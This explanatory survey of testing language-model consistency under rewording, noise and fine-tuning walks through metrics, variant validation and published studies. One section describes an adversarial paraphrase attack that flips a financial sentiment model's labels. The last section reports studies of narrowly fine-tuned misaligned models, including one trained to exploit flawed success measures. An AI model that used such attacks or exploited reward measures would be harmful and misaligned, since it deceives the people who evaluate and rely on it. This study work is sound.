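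False alarms may not cancel out when the shop compares two models on the same variants. Suppose the shop left the "still waiting" message in its invariance test. A sorter that correctly labelled it a complaint would fail, while a cruder model that labelled every mention of money a refund request would pass. If fine-tuning made the sorter better at recognising complaints, the faulty test would make it look less consistent.

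Cho and colleagues also compared the results with the datasets' own labels. In about 11% of groups, the model answered the original correctly but violated the relation. An accuracy test on the original would have missed these problems, although some of them are false alarms too. In another 27% or so, the model satisfied the relation but its original answer was wrong, so consistency tests can't replace labelled tests.

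### Checking that variants are valid

Human screening is the most direct remedy. Otmakhova and colleagues asked GPT-4o to edit test items in 17 ways, from spelling mistakes to negation and dialect, and discarded any variants that had changed more than expected. For four classification tasks, people checked the remaining variants in two stages, with four annotators for each variant. In the first stage, the annotators checked whether each variant contained the intended change and was still fluent. For most types of edit, 70% to 90% of the variants passed. In the second stage, the annotators chose the correct label for each variant without knowing the original's label. They could also answer "Not sure" (or "Neutral" for sentiment), and the researchers dropped variants that received this answer because their correct label was unclear.

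In the second stage, people judge the correct label of each variant instead of assuming it. When an edit did change the correct label, the researchers kept the variant and expected the model's answer to change with it. This requires people to label data again, which metamorphic testing was meant to avoid, but the shop would need to label each variant only once and could then reuse the set for every later checkpoint. The effort is more worthwhile for natural rewrites, whose meaning is the hardest to check by program. Otmakhova and colleagues also found that natural changes of syntax or style, and especially negation, generally disrupted models more than flipped letters did.

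Automatic filters take less work. Chen and Besenk used a model to estimate the probability that the original followed from the variant, and that the variant followed from the original. They rejected the variant if either probability was too low. They also rejected variants whose perplexity had risen too far, a sign of unnatural text. When they deleted influential words from film reviews, 17.57% of the variants changed the prediction of DistilBERT, a small model. The filters removed about nine in ten of these apparent failures, leaving 1.71% of all variants.

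People judged that 94.7% of the variants accepted by the meaning filter had kept their original label, which is encouraging, but the filter required a probability of only 0.08. One of Chen and Besenk's examples changes "It provides a fresh perspective" to "It provides a fresh, albeit terrible, perspective". The changed sentence scores 0.65, though a reader could reasonably doubt that the review is still positive.

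A third option is to look for bias in the whole set of variants. Wu, Jiang and Aragam (2026), in *Is This Your Final Answer?*, put an irrelevant sentence in front of each question. Before an arithmetic problem about visitors to Buckingham Palace, for example, they added a remark that many tourists had visited an ancient castle at the weekend. Such sentences should be neutral, meaning that they neither reveal the answer nor point away from it. To check this, Wu and colleagues had 26 models answer a set of school statistics questions 30 times with the added context and 30 times without it, and for each question they calculated:

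Δ = correct answers with added context − correct answers without it

The values of Δ centred near zero for all 26 models. They would have been mostly positive if the sentences had regularly contained hints, and mostly negative if the sentences had regularly misled the models.

As Wu and colleagues acknowledge, this doesn't prove that each sentence was neutral. Suppose that of 100 added sentences, 10 hint at the right answer and raise Δ by five, while 10 others suggest a wrong answer and lower it by five. These effects average to zero, but all 20 sentences are invalid and will make the model look inconsistent. Examining the variants one by one would help. If one added sentence pushes most models towards the same wrong answer, it has probably changed the question. The check also covered only one of the study's six benchmarks, and it can't work for directional tests, where the correct answer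 is supposed to change.

### Changing words and changing structure

A nonzero shift in average accuracy is just as hard to interpret as a shift of zero. Kostić, Fallon and colleagues (2026) compared two ways of rewording benchmark questions in *Same Meaning, Different Scores*. For lexical variants, a language model replaced words with synonyms. For syntactic variants, it kept the words as far as possible but rearranged the sentence, for instance from active to passive. The researchers ran 23 models at temperature zero on MMLU, a large multiple-choice test of general and academic knowledge. Lexical changes lowered accuracy by an average of 7.72 percentage points, and syntactic changes lowered it by 1.64.

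Kostić and colleagues conclude that models depend more on familiar words than on grammatical structure, but the way the variants were written could explain part of the difference between the lexical and syntactic results. In the paper's example, a question about Abraham Maslow has the correct answer "Hierarchy of needs", which the lexical variant changes to "Ladder of necessities". A student who knew the established name of Maslow's theory might hesitate over the new version. Kostić and colleagues instructed the language model to preserve specialist terms, but it evidently did not always do so, and they report no human check. The lexical variants also changed the question and all four answer options, while the syntactic example left the options alone, so the comparison mixes the type of change with the amount of change.

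Results on the SQuAD benchmark, where models find the answer to a question in a passage, also fit this explanation. Here the researchers made sure that the synonym replacements did not alter the answer. Word overlap with the correct answer fell by an average of 3.38 points under lexical changes and 2.72 under syntactic ones. The gap between these two losses was much smaller than on MMLU, though the two tasks also differ in other ways.

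On MMLU, larger models also tended to lose more accuracy under lexical changes, though they aren't necessarily more fragile. Llama-3.2-1B scored 25.7% on the original questions, about what guessing among four options would achieve, so it had almost no accuracy to lose. GPT-OSS-120b started at 86.1% and lost 9.7 points. The shop's test should vary the ordinary words in a message but keep product names and set terms such as "store credit", which have a specific meaning.

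### Aiming at the words a model relies on

A random paraphrase may leave the most important word in a text unchanged, so Chen and Besenk tried to find that word first. They fine-tuned small models (66 million to 500 million parameters) to classify film reviews, news stories and software issue reports. They then used occlusion, which hides one word at a time and measures how far the model's prediction shifts. A separate language model rewrote the text to remove or weaken the most influential word, for example by changing "superb" to "good".

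Chen and Besenk report that explanation-guided testing found 2.30 times as many verified failures as rule-based edits, where a verified failure is a changed prediction on a variant that passed the automatic filters. But the guided method also used a language model to write its variants, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of guidance. When the same language model weakened or removed the most influential word, 4.63% of variants produced a verified failure, compared with 3.91% for a randomly chosen word, a small but statistically significant difference. When the language model inserted distracting words, guidance made no significant difference (2.76% compared with 2.67%).

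Fluent rewriting seems to have mattered more. Across guided and random word choices together, variants rewritten by a language model produced verified failures 4.27% of the time, compared with 1.48% for simple deletion. The true advantage of rewriting could be larger, because the filters accepted 37.5% of deletions, while people considered only 19.3% both fluent and faithful to the original label.

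The explanations are still useful for diagnosis. Removing the name of the news agency AFP from a headline about European stocks changed the topic one model chose, which suggests that the model had learned to associate agencies with subjects. In software reports, deleting the word "bug" could change the label even when the rest of the text clearly described an error. The shop could use the same technique to check whether its sorter depends on exclamation marks.

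Guided variants are less suitable for estimating how often the sorter will fail in practice, because they come from a deliberate search for weak points and real customers don't choose their words that way. They can also distort a comparison between checkpoints. If the shop selected influential words using only the fine-tuned sorter, the variants would target that sorter's weak points rather than the starting model's. It would be fairer to find the influential words for each model separately, combine the two sets of variants, and run both models on all of them.

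## How is consistency scored, and why can accuracy hide inconsistency?

Suppose the shop runs 100 messages through its sorter twice, once as customers wrote them and once reworded. The sorter labels 70 correctly both times, 10 correctly only in the original wording, 10 correctly only in the new wording, and 10 incorrectly both times. Its accuracy is 80% on each version, so comparing the two accuracies doesn't show that rewording changed whether the label was correct for 20 of the messages.

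Accuracy misses this because the gains on some messages cancel the losses on others. Several of the usual consistency scores have the same weakness.

| Score | What it measures | Result in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Flip rate | Share of messages whose label differs between the original and the variant | 20% |
| Pairwise agreement | Chance that two randomly chosen versions of a message get the same label | 0.8 |
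| Standard deviation of accuracy | How much accuracy varies from one wording to another | 0 |
| Relative performance drop | Share of the original accuracy that the variant loses | 0% |
| Worst-variant accuracy | Accuracy on the least favourable wording | 80% |
| Correct on every variant | Share of messages that the sorter gets right however they are worded | 70% |

The middle three use only overall accuracy, so they detect no inconsistency here. The first two results hold only if the sorter gave the same wrong label both times to the 10 messages it never got right. If it gave each of them two different wrong labels, the flip rate would be 30%.

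### How the scores behave

The flip rate treats one wording as the reference, which makes sense when that wording is what customers really wrote. With several equally natural wordings, pairwise agreement is fairer. Hejabi, Rahmati and colleagues (2025), in *Flip-Flop Consistency*, calculate it for each item as:

P = Σ n_c(n_c − 1) / V(V − 1)

V is the number of variants, n_c is the number of variants that received label c, and the sum runs over the labels. With five variants and two labels there are three possible splits:

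| Split of the five labels | Calculation | Pairwise agreement |
|---|---|---|
| 5-0 | (5×4 + 0) / 20 | 1 |
| 4-1 | (4×3 + 1×0) / 20 | 0.6 |
| 3-2 | (3×2 + 2×1) / 20 | 0.4 |

If one of five variants gets a different answer from the other four, pairwise agreement falls by 0.4 because four of the ten pairs disagree. The flip rate in this case depends on which wording is the reference. It is 25% if the reference is one of the four that agree and 100% if it is the one that differs. Averaged over all five choices of reference, the flip rate is 40%, or one minus the pairwise agreement.

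With five variants, the lowest possible agreement is 0.4 for a classifier with two labels, such as a spam filter, and 0 for one with five or more. A score of 0.4 is therefore the worst possible result for the spam filter but not for the other classifier. Agreement scores are only comparable between tests with the same number of variants and labels.

The standard deviation of accuracy helps measure how much a benchmark score depends on the wording of the instructions. Hejabi and colleagues prefer it to the gap between the best and worst wording, because a single unusual wording can determine the gap.

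The relative drop is the original accuracy minus the variant's accuracy, divided by the original accuracy. It can give a very different impression from the drop in percentage points. In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) found that typing errors lowered the accuracy of both GPT-5 and Llama 3.1 8B by 9.32 percentage points, averaged over six multiple-choice benchmarks. But GPT-5 started at 74.0% and Llama at 43.5%, so the relative drops were 12.6% and 21.4%. Evaluators who report "a 9% drop" should specify whether it is relative or in percentage points.

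Worst-variant accuracy suits a cautious buyer, but it depends on how many variants the evaluators try and how harsh those variants are. Adding a variant can lower the worst result but never raise it. Romanou and colleagues altered individual words and spacing in six ways, and GPT-5 lost 9.3 points under the worst of these and 5.5 points on average.

The share of items correct on every variant also falls as variants are added. If a model gets each variant right 90% of the time and its errors are independent, it will get both variants right for 81% of items when there are two, but all of them right for only 35% when there are ten. This score also doesn't separate items on which the model is unstable from items it always gets wrong. In the shop's example, the missing 30% consists of 20 messages of the first kind and 10 of the second.

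### A constant answer is perfectly consistent

A sorter that labels everything "complaint" passes every invariance test, with a flip rate of zero, pairwise agreement of 1 and no variation in accuracy. Any consistency score therefore needs to be reported with accuracy, which is why Hejabi and colleagues report both.

In their results on WiC, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct had a pairwise agreement of 85% across differently worded prompts, among the highest of the 11 datasets. Its mean F1 score, which combines the share of positive cases a model finds with the share of its positive answers that are right, was only 11.45 out of 100. A model that gave the same answer to nearly every question could produce these scores. Training the model to agree with its own majority answer then raised agreement to 87% and lowered F1 to 9.99.

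A statistic such as Fleiss' kappa, which corrects for the agreement expected by chance, doesn't reliably solve the problem, because kappa behaves oddly when one label dominates. Hejabi and colleagues leave it out. For the sorter that always answers "complaint", chance agreement is 100%, so calculating kappa would require dividing zero by zero.

Stability is also the wrong goal in directional tests, where the answer should change. *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (2026) reports that models changed their answers in only 28.9% to 62.6% of cases when researchers negated prompts the models had originally answered correctly. A flip rate that combined invariance and directional tests would count the unchanged answers as successes.

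### Why the unchanged prompt needs a second run

Submitting each unchanged message twice, as a control, shows how much of the flip rate comes from random sampling. If the sorter changes its label on 8% of reworded messages and 5% of unchanged ones, most of the 8% is probably due to random sampling.

A little algebra shows what the comparison can establish. Take a message with two possible labels, and let p be the probability that the sorter answers "complaint" to the original wording and q the probability that it does so for the new one. The chances of disagreement are then:

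- Two runs of the original: 2p(1 − p)
- Two runs of the reworded message: 2q(1 − q)
- One run of each: p(1 − q) + q(1 − p)

Subtracting the average of the first two from the third leaves (p − q)², which is zero only if the wording doesn't change the probabilities. With p = 0.9 and q = 0.7, the labels differ between the wordings 34% of the time. Repeats of the two wordings differ 18% and 42% of the time, an average of 30%, so the excess is 4 percentage points. If only the original were repeated, the excess would be 16 points, partly because the sorter's labels vary more with the new wording. Repeating the unchanged prompt is the minimum control, and repeating both prompts is better.

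In *Probing Instruction Execution Stability of Large Language Models under Semantic Paraphrase*, Maiti and Chowdhury (2026) had eight open models sort 4,000 news items into four categories, using one basic prompt and three paraphrases of it. As a control, they ran each prompt three times. Qwen2.5-7B gave the same label in all three runs of the basic prompt for 97.7% of items. Its labels under the basic prompt and the first paraphrase agreed for 94.1% of items. The paraphrase therefore had a small effect on the labels.

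### Flips under irrelevant text

Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026), in *The Illusion of Robustness*, looked for hidden flips in much stronger models. They took up to 500 questions from each of four benchmarks and put about 10,000 tokens (words or word fragments) of meaningless text in front of each question. The text consisted of random strings of letters, so it could neither help nor mislead a reader. They asked each question 20 times without the text and twice with each of ten different texts. Much as Wu and colleagues did, they then calculated a difference Δ for each question, here the share of correct answers with the text minus the share without it. The average of Δ over all questions is the change in accuracy. Zhang and colleagues add two scores. *Instability* is the average size of Δ when its sign is ignored, so gains and losses no longer cancel. *Worst-tail degradation* is the average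 loss on the 10% of questions that suffered most. These are some of the results on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU test, with changes in percentage points:

| Model | Accuracy without the text | Change in accuracy | Instability | Worst-tail degradation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 80.2% | +0.3 | 2.4 | 10.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 81.2% | −2.1 | 4.6 | 26.2 |
| GPT-4.1 | 78.0% | 0.0 | 4.3 | 19.7 |
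| Grok 4.20 | 67.9% | +0.1 | 5.4 | 21.4 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 74.9% | −3.6 | 8.3 | 47.3 |

GPT-4.1's accuracy didn't move at all, yet on the worst-hit tenth of the questions its chance of answering correctly fell by about 20 points.

These figures already exclude an estimate of the noise. Both scores would be above zero even if the text had no effect, because 20 answers give only a rough estimate of a probability. To estimate the noise, Zhang and colleagues repeatedly drew two sets of answers from the runs without the text and scored them as if one set had come from runs with it. Noise accounted for 10.6 of the 20.6 points of worst-tail degradation they first measured for GPT-5.5, and 5.3 of the 6.6 points of instability for gpt-oss-120b on GPQA, a set of hard science questions.

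Some questions fall in the worst tail by chance, which can make the worst-tail loss look larger than it is. To check for this, Zhang and colleagues picked the worst 10% of questions using half of the runs and measured the loss on those questions in the other half. GPT-5.4 still lost 29 points, so chance alone doesn't explain the loss.

Instability may understate the problem because Δ is averaged over the ten texts before its sign is removed. If five texts help with a question and five hurt equally, their effects cancel and the question counts as stable.

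Different models flipped on different questions. The correlation of Δ between models averaged 0.00 on MMLU-Pro, although each model's own pattern was fairly repeatable. A list of fragile questions from one model is therefore of little use for testing another. A model's uncertainty about a question somewhat predicted the size of the change but almost never its direction, so it is also hard to predict which questions a model will do worse on.

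The models in the table ran without a reasoning step. When GPT-4.1 reasoned step by step, its instability on MMLU-Pro fell from 4.3 to 1.3 and its worst-tail degradation from 19.7 to 6.4. Low accuracy can also keep these scores low, as it did for Llama-3.2-1B on reworded questions. GPT-4.1 had an instability of only 1.0 on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of extremely hard questions, but answered 3.8% of them correctly.

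### Rankings and variance in Brittlebench

Wording can also change which model looks best if it affects models unequally. Romanou and colleagues applied 15 kinds of edit to the benchmarks, including typing errors, extra spaces, personas, quotation marks around the prompt and paraphrases. A single kind of edit changed the ranking of six open-weight models in 63% of cases.

Any change of order counts towards the 63%, including a swap between two models that were nearly level. Two of the six, Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 70B, averaged 66.4% and 64.7% on the original questions, so a small shift could reverse them. The rank correlations better show how large the changes were. Swapping two neighbours in a list of six gives a correlation of 0.94. Spaces around punctuation gave an average of 0.91, about what a swap or two would produce, but padding the prompt with quotation marks or blank lines seriously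 reordered the models, giving 0.63 to 0.67.

Some of that reordering may come from formatting. Quotation marks cut Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy from 43.5% to 21.9%, below the 25% expected from guessing among four options. A score that low probably means the model often failed to return an answer the scoring program could read.

Romanou and colleagues also estimate that perturbations account for up to half of a model's performance variance. They record each answer as 1 if it is correct and 0 if not, and split the variance of these scores into two parts:

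total variance = variance between items + average variance within items

The first part is large when a model always gets some items right and always gets others wrong. The second is large when editing an item changes whether the model gets it right. *Brittleness* is the second part divided by the total.

In the shop's example, total variance is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. The variance within each message is 0 for the 80 messages whose result stayed the same and 0.25 for the 20 whose result changed, so it averages 0.05. Brittleness is 0.05 / 0.16, or 31%, even though accuracy was identical on both versions.

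Suppose another sorter gets 90 messages right both times, 5 right then wrong, and 5 wrong then right. It is more accurate (95%) and changes on half as many messages, but its brittleness is worse, at 0.025 / 0.0475, or 53%, because it gets no messages wrong both times. "Half of the variance" therefore doesn't mean that half of the answers changed or that accuracy halved.

The estimate is also an upper limit. Romanou and colleagues acknowledge that they ran each item only once under each edit, so they cannot separate the edit's effect from random variation between runs. Some edits were also severe. The default typo setting gave every word a 50% chance of containing a typo, a higher error rate than most of the shop's customers would have. Paraphrases, which are closer to what the shop cares about, lowered Claude Opus 4.5's score by at most 0.4 points on average, but lowered GPT-5's by as much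 as 5.7.

### Scoring free text

The shop can compare labels exactly. But if the model drafts replies to customers, two good replies will rarely match word for word, so the shop needs a rule for deciding whether they give the same answer.

*Embedding similarity* needs the least compute. An embedding model turns each text into a list of numbers, and the score is the cosine of the angle between the two lists, with 1 meaning they point in the same direction. This method works well on paraphrases. *Reasoning on the Manifold* (2026) describes one that scores about 0.93, although word-by-word matching gives it only about 0.3.

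But embeddings can miss small changes that reverse the meaning. In *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026), a sentence saying that additional funding may be available for a grant programme had a similarity score of 0.96 with a near-identical version that said "may very well be available". Negating one of the sentences raised the score to 0.98. Embeddings can also miss changed numbers, so a reply promising a £20 refund could look almost the same as one promising £200. Romanou and colleagues cite an average similarity of 0.962 between original and edited questions as evidence that their edits preserved the meaning. Given the negation example, their human checks are much better evidence.

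The low end of the scale is also misleading, since explanations about unrelated questions still scored 0.30 to 0.40 in *Optimizing Large Language Models for Causality Assessment in Pharmacovigilance* (2026). A shared layout can also raise scores, so *Measuring and Improving Behavioral Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026) removed the repeated field names from structured replies and scored them again, and the result held.

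Evaluators can test an embedding score against human or model judgements before relying on it. *Evolving Language Models without Labels* (2025) did so for solutions to mathematics problems. A separate language model classified 90.6% of the low-similarity pairs as using different approaches, but only 77.2% of the high-similarity pairs as using the same one. Low similarity was therefore a more reliable sign of different approaches than high similarity was of a shared one.

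A *judge model* assesses whether answers are correct or equivalent, so it can treat "unknown" and "the passage doesn't say" as the same answer. *Flaw or Artifact?* (2025) found that using a judge greatly reduced the variation in accuracy across paraphrased prompts, and that the judge's decisions agreed closely with human annotators'. It concludes that much of the apparent sensitivity to wording comes from the scoring method. That is plausible where rigid scoring rejects correct answers, but individual answers can still change when accuracy is steady, as the shop's 100 messages show.

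Judges make errors too, as Llama Guard did with single-letter replies. A judge's decisions may also depend on how its instructions are worded. *JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026) provides a benchmark for this problem. The shop should therefore keep the judge and its instructions fixed, and check a sample of its decisions by hand.

*Exact constraint checks* test whether an answer meets stated rules, such as containing the right order number. They are repeatable and catch failures that a reader might overlook. Maiti and Chowdhury required each model to return its label in JSON, with a short quotation and three key terms copied from the news item. Qwen2.5-7B met all the requirements in 50.3% of its outputs under the basic prompt but in only 0.7% under the first paraphrase, where software that depended on the format would almost always have failed. The labels hardly changed between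 the two prompts.

These checks measure only what the rules cover. A correctly formatted reply can contain the wrong label, and a model can break the rules consistently. Olmo-3-7B met them in 11.7% of its outputs under the basic prompt, but the verdict was the same in all three runs for 94.5% of items, mostly because the model kept failing. Exact checks can also give the wrong idea of why a model failed. When Romanou and colleagues split words in programming tasks, models copied the stray spaces into their code, writing "numbe r" for "number", and the code failed its tests even where the logic was sound. That failure matters to anyone who wants to run the code, but it is weak evidence that the model misunderstood the task.

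For its draft replies, the shop could check amounts, dates and order numbers exactly, and use a judge to decide whether two replies promise the customer the same thing. It could use embedding similarity to find the least similar pairs for a person to read first. It should report the results separately, because a close match in tone could raise an average enough to hide a wrong refund.

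## Does fine-tuning make a model more or less consistent?

Fine-tuning can make a model more or less consistent. In the most careful before-and-after experiment, it made two small models much less sensitive to the wording of their instructions and had no clear effect on a larger one. Other researchers have found tuned models that were more sensitive to small changes in a prompt, or that gave contradictory answers when asked the same question again. These results conflict less than they appear to, because the experiments varied different things.

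### Rewording the instruction

A team that fine-tunes a model usually puts the same instruction in front of every training example. Choi (2026), in *When Does Supervised Fine-Tuning Reduce Instruction Sensitivity?*, tested whether a model trained this way still works when someone rewords the instruction.

The task was search ranking. For each query, the model judged 100 candidate passages as "Relevant" or "Irrelevant", and Choi ranked the passages by how much more probable the model found the first label than the second. The measure of success was nDCG@10, which rewards a ranking for placing relevant passages near the top of its first ten results. It is multiplied by 100 here. Choi tested each checkpoint under ten instructions that asked for the same judgement and did not appear in training. Instruction sensitivity, S, is the standard deviation of the ten scores, and the effect of fine-tuning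 is:

ΔS = S after fine-tuning − S before fine-tuning

A negative ΔS means that the wording of the instruction matters less than before.

Choi fine-tuned three instruction-tuned Qwen3 models, with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters. Each was trained with LoRA on 10,000 query-passage pairs, using three seeds. Some runs used a short training instruction that asked whether the passage answered the query, and others used a long one that defined relevance in detail.

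| Model | Training instruction | Mean score, before → after | Sensitivity, before → after | 95% interval for ΔS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B | Short | 37.5 → 52.4 | 9.05 → 2.65 | −8.5 to −4.2 |
| 1.7B | Long | 37.5 → 50.2 | 9.05 → 2.99 | −7.8 to −4.1 |
| 4B | Short | 63.8 → 72.4 | 3.32 → 1.43 | −3.4 to −0.7 |
| 4B | Long | 63.8 → 71.0 | 3.32 → 1.52 | −3.2 to −0.5 |
| 8B | Short | 71.0 → 74.1 | 1.26 → 0.86 | −1.5 to +0.3 |
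| 8B | Long | 71.0 → 72.9 | 1.26 → 1.89 | −0.7 to +1.7 |

Sensitivity fell by 54% to 71% at the two smaller sizes. Much of the improvement came from instructions that had worked badly before. When the 1.7B model was trained with the short instruction, its score on the worst test instruction rose from 20.0 to 48.0, while its score on the best one rose only from 47.5 to 54.2. Presumably the model had learned the task from the examples and no longer depended on the instruction for a description of it. The 8B model had less room to improve because it was already less sensitive before tuning than the 4B model was afterwards.

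At 8B, both intervals include zero, so neither change is reliable, but the difference between the two training instructions is. Sensitivity was 1.03 points higher after training with the long instruction than with the short one, with an interval of 0.2 to 1.7. The difference can be reliable even though the changes are not, because both values of ΔS subtract the same uncertain starting value, which cancels when one is subtracted from the other. A third instruction, more explicit than the short one but less detailed than the long one, gave almost the same gap (1.06 points), and both gaps had the same sign in all three seeds.

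One possible reason is that the 8B model came to depend on the detailed definition in the long instruction. After training with that instruction, its average score over all ten test instructions rose, but its score on one that simply asked whether the passage answered the query fell from 70.2 to 69.0. However, that score varied by about two points between seeds, and Choi does not attribute the results to any single property of the instructions, because the longer ones were also more explicit.

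Results from other models of similar size are inconclusive. Gemma-2-9B showed a smaller gap in the same direction, with an interval that includes zero, and Mistral-7B showed no such gap. For Qwen3-8B, at least, the short training instruction gave both the higher mean score and the lower sensitivity, so there was no trade-off between the two.

### Two ways of scoring, two conclusions

Choi ran a second experiment on product search, in which Qwen3-8B judged whether a product matched a shopper's query. Choi tuned the model with either of two instructions, E1 or E10, and this time scored each checkpoint in two ways. *Generative scoring* lets the model write its answer and reads the label from the text. *Likelihood scoring*, which Choi calls forced choice, picks whichever of the two labels the model gives the higher probability.

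| Scoring | Accuracy before → after (E1, E10) | Sensitivity before | Sensitivity after E1 | Sensitivity after E10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generative | 65.6% → 67.2%, 67.0% | 1.21 | 1.41 | 1.71 |
| Likelihood | 65.5% → 67.4%, 67.2% | 1.36 | 1.19 | 1.38 |

An evaluator who used generative scoring would conclude that fine-tuning had made the model more sensitive to wording, while one who used likelihood scoring would see no increase. Formatting failures can't explain the difference, because over 99.8% of the generated answers were valid labels.

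Choi does not identify the cause, but the two methods can disagree when the labels have similar probabilities, even if every answer is valid. Suppose "Relevant" is a single token with a probability of 0.48, while "Irrelevant" consists of two tokens, the first with a probability of 0.50 and the second with 0.94. Generation picks the most probable first token and produces "Irrelevant". Likelihood scoring multiplies the two token probabilities, gets 0.47 for "Irrelevant", and chooses "Relevant".

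The evidence here is weaker than in the ranking experiment. The changes are half a point or less, and Choi gives no confidence intervals for them. The ten test instructions also included the two used in training, E1 and E10, and each tuned model scored highest on the instruction it was trained with. Leaving E1 out of the scores averaged over seeds turns the increase under generative scoring after training with E1 into a decrease, from about 1.2 points to less than 1. The increase after training with E10 remains when E10 is left out.

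The scoring method should match how the product uses the model. The online shop's sorter writes its labels, so the shop should use generative scoring for both the starting model and the tuned one. A search engine that ranks by probability should be evaluated with likelihoods.

### Tuned models that react more to wording

Choi started with models that could already follow instructions. In *On the Effect of Instruction Tuning Loss on Generalization*, Chatterjee, Renduchintala and colleagues (2025) started with five base models, which had only learned to continue text. They tuned each model separately on three general collections of requests and answers. They measured sensitivity with POSIX, an index of how much the probability a model assigns to the same response changes when the prompt is misspelled, reworded or reformatted. The tuned models were often more sensitive than the base models,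 and Llama-3-8B became more sensitive with all three collections.

Part of this increase may come from the model learning to respond to requests, since a base model that largely ignores requests will be largely unaffected by their wording. POSIX measures probabilities, which can change a great deal without changing the answer, so a higher index doesn't necessarily mean more wrong or contradictory answers.

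Chatterjee and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether the usual training objective was to blame. Instruction tuning normally penalises a model only for errors in predicting the response and ignores the prompt. They gave each part its own weight:

loss = −(λₚ × log-probability of the prompt + λᵣ × log-probability of the response) / number of tokens counted

The usual objective sets λₚ to 0 and the response weight, λᵣ, to 1. Among 35 combinations of weights tested on each of 15 pairings of model and dataset, this one gave the lowest sensitivity only once. That is weak evidence against it, because any single setting out of 35 would rarely come first. Lower response weights consistently reduced sensitivity, which is better evidence and suggests that the usual objective does add to sensitivity.

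### The financial sentiment result

FinBERT is a version of BERT fine-tuned to label financial sentences as positive, negative or neutral. In *Battle of Transformers*, Leippold and Turetken (2024) had GPT-4o rewrite such sentences without changing their meaning, and report that a substantial proportion of the labels changed. The exact figures are second-hand, from *How to Break a Financial Sentiment Model Without Changing What It Means*, tommijohnsen's newsletter review of the version published in 2026. According to the review, FinBERT's accuracy fell from 97.2% to 71.0% on paraphrases of the corpus it had been tuned on, and FinGPT's, another financial model, fell from 99.2% to 78.5%.

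The 97.2% is plausible because *Can News Predict the Market?* (2026) reports the same accuracy for FinBERT on the sentences in that corpus whose sentiment all annotators agreed on. It reports 89.0% on the larger set that includes disputed sentences, so the paraphrase test probably used the clearest ones. FinBERT had also trained on this corpus, so some of the 26-point fall may be the usual difference in accuracy between familiar and new sentences.

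The 71.0% does not represent ordinary paraphrases either. GPT-4o wrote 25 versions of each sentence, and the attack ranked them by a ratio:

similarity to the original according to GPT-4o / similarity to the original according to the target model

A high ratio marks a paraphrase that is almost identical to the original according to GPT-4o but that the target model represents very differently. The attack tried only the three paraphrases with the highest ratios, and GPT-4o had to confirm that the sentiment was the same. The newsletter calls this a black-box attack, which would need no access to the target model's internals. The 2024 abstract calls it white-box, which fits better because the ratio uses the target model's representations.

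Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari (2026), in *Generalised Eigenvalue Geometry of Semantic Adversarial Attacks*, treat such an attack as a search for the worst case and work out how far it can get. Let η be the largest change in meaning that the attacker allows, as measured by a reference model such as GPT-4o. For small changes, the sentence can then move in the target model's internal space by at most about:

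η × √λ*

Here λ* is the largest possible ratio between the squared movement in the target model and the squared movement in the reference model. If η is 0.1 and λ* is 9, the limit is 0.3. As far as the approximation holds, no such paraphrase can change the label of a sentence that is more than 0.3 from the boundary between two labels. Fine-tuning may push sentences further from the boundary, which protects them, while also making the model react more strongly to particular words, which raises λ*.

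The newsletter's examples suggest that FinBERT reacts too strongly to some words. FinBERT labelled the news as positive if a company "narrowed" its net loss, but changing the verb to "fell" could turn the label negative, although a falling loss is good news. A tuned model can therefore be fragile, but we can't tell from these examples whether tuning made it so, because BERT has no sentiment classifier before fine-tuning and so no earlier score to compare. A fairer test would start from a general assistant that can already label sentiment.

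### Contradictions between repeated answers

A model can also be inconsistent when the input doesn't change. In *An Investigation of Model Coherence*, Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues (2026) asked each model the same 175 questions 20 times and looked for answers that nobody could sincerely hold at the same time.

Answers can vary without contradicting each other. An ambiguous question can be read in several ways, and someone with no preference between two options may pick a different one each time. Graham and colleagues therefore chose short questions that have one natural reading and either high stakes or a clearly desirable answer, such as whether it is fine to drive home after four beers. The models could answer freely, and a model that always said it had no preference counted as consistent.

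A judge model, Claude Opus 4.8, sorted each set of 20 answers into groups of compatible positions. The score is the entropy of the groups:

H = −Σ pₖ ln pₖ

Here pₖ is the share of answers in group k. H is measured in nats, and eᴴ is the equivalent number of equally common positions.

| How the 20 answers split | Entropy (nats) | Equivalent number of positions |
|---|---|---|
| All compatible | 0 | 1 |
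| 19 and 1 | 0.20 | 1.2 |
| 10 and 10 | 0.69 | 2 |
| Five groups of 4 | 1.61 | 5 |

Sixteen general models from OpenAI and Anthropic averaged 0.06 nats. A model would get that score if its answers were unanimous on 70% of the questions and split 19 to 1 on the rest. Narrow fine-tunes of GPT-4.1 scored between 0.10 and 0.85 nats higher. The insecure-code model from research on emergent misalignment scored 0.89, or about 2.4 positions per question. When asked 20 times who it was, it gave five incompatible identities, while GPT-4.1 always gave the same one.

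This complicates claims that narrow training gives a model a new character. Another tuned model had learned biographical details that match Adolf Hitler's. It often identified itself as Hitler, but it was just as likely to answer "Hitler" when users asked who *they* were. The rate of misaligned answers doesn't show whether a model has a stable persona or a confused mixture of associations.

Lost ability may explain some of the contradictions. The two least consistent models, the insecure-code model and one trained to exploit flawed measures of success, scored 78% and 74% on the GSM8K mathematics test, compared with 94% for GPT-4.1. But the Hitler model scored 95%, the two models tuned on politically slanted economics answers scored 94% and 95%, and all three still contradicted themselves more than GPT-4.1 did. Fine-tuning can therefore make a model less consistent without lowering its mathematics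 score.

The judge seems dependable enough for differences of this size. A smaller judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, agreed with it in 92% of cases on whether a set contained more than one position. A separate check with embeddings is less convincing because, although it split 95% of the sets that the judge had split, it found an average of 6.3 groups per set compared with the judge's 1.5, so it would have split most sets anyway.

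The choice of training data is a bigger limitation. Most of these models were trained on data designed to cause bad or strange behaviour, and none was trained on a narrow but wholly benign task such as sorting customer messages. So the experiment can't separate the effect of narrow training from the effect of bad or slanted content.

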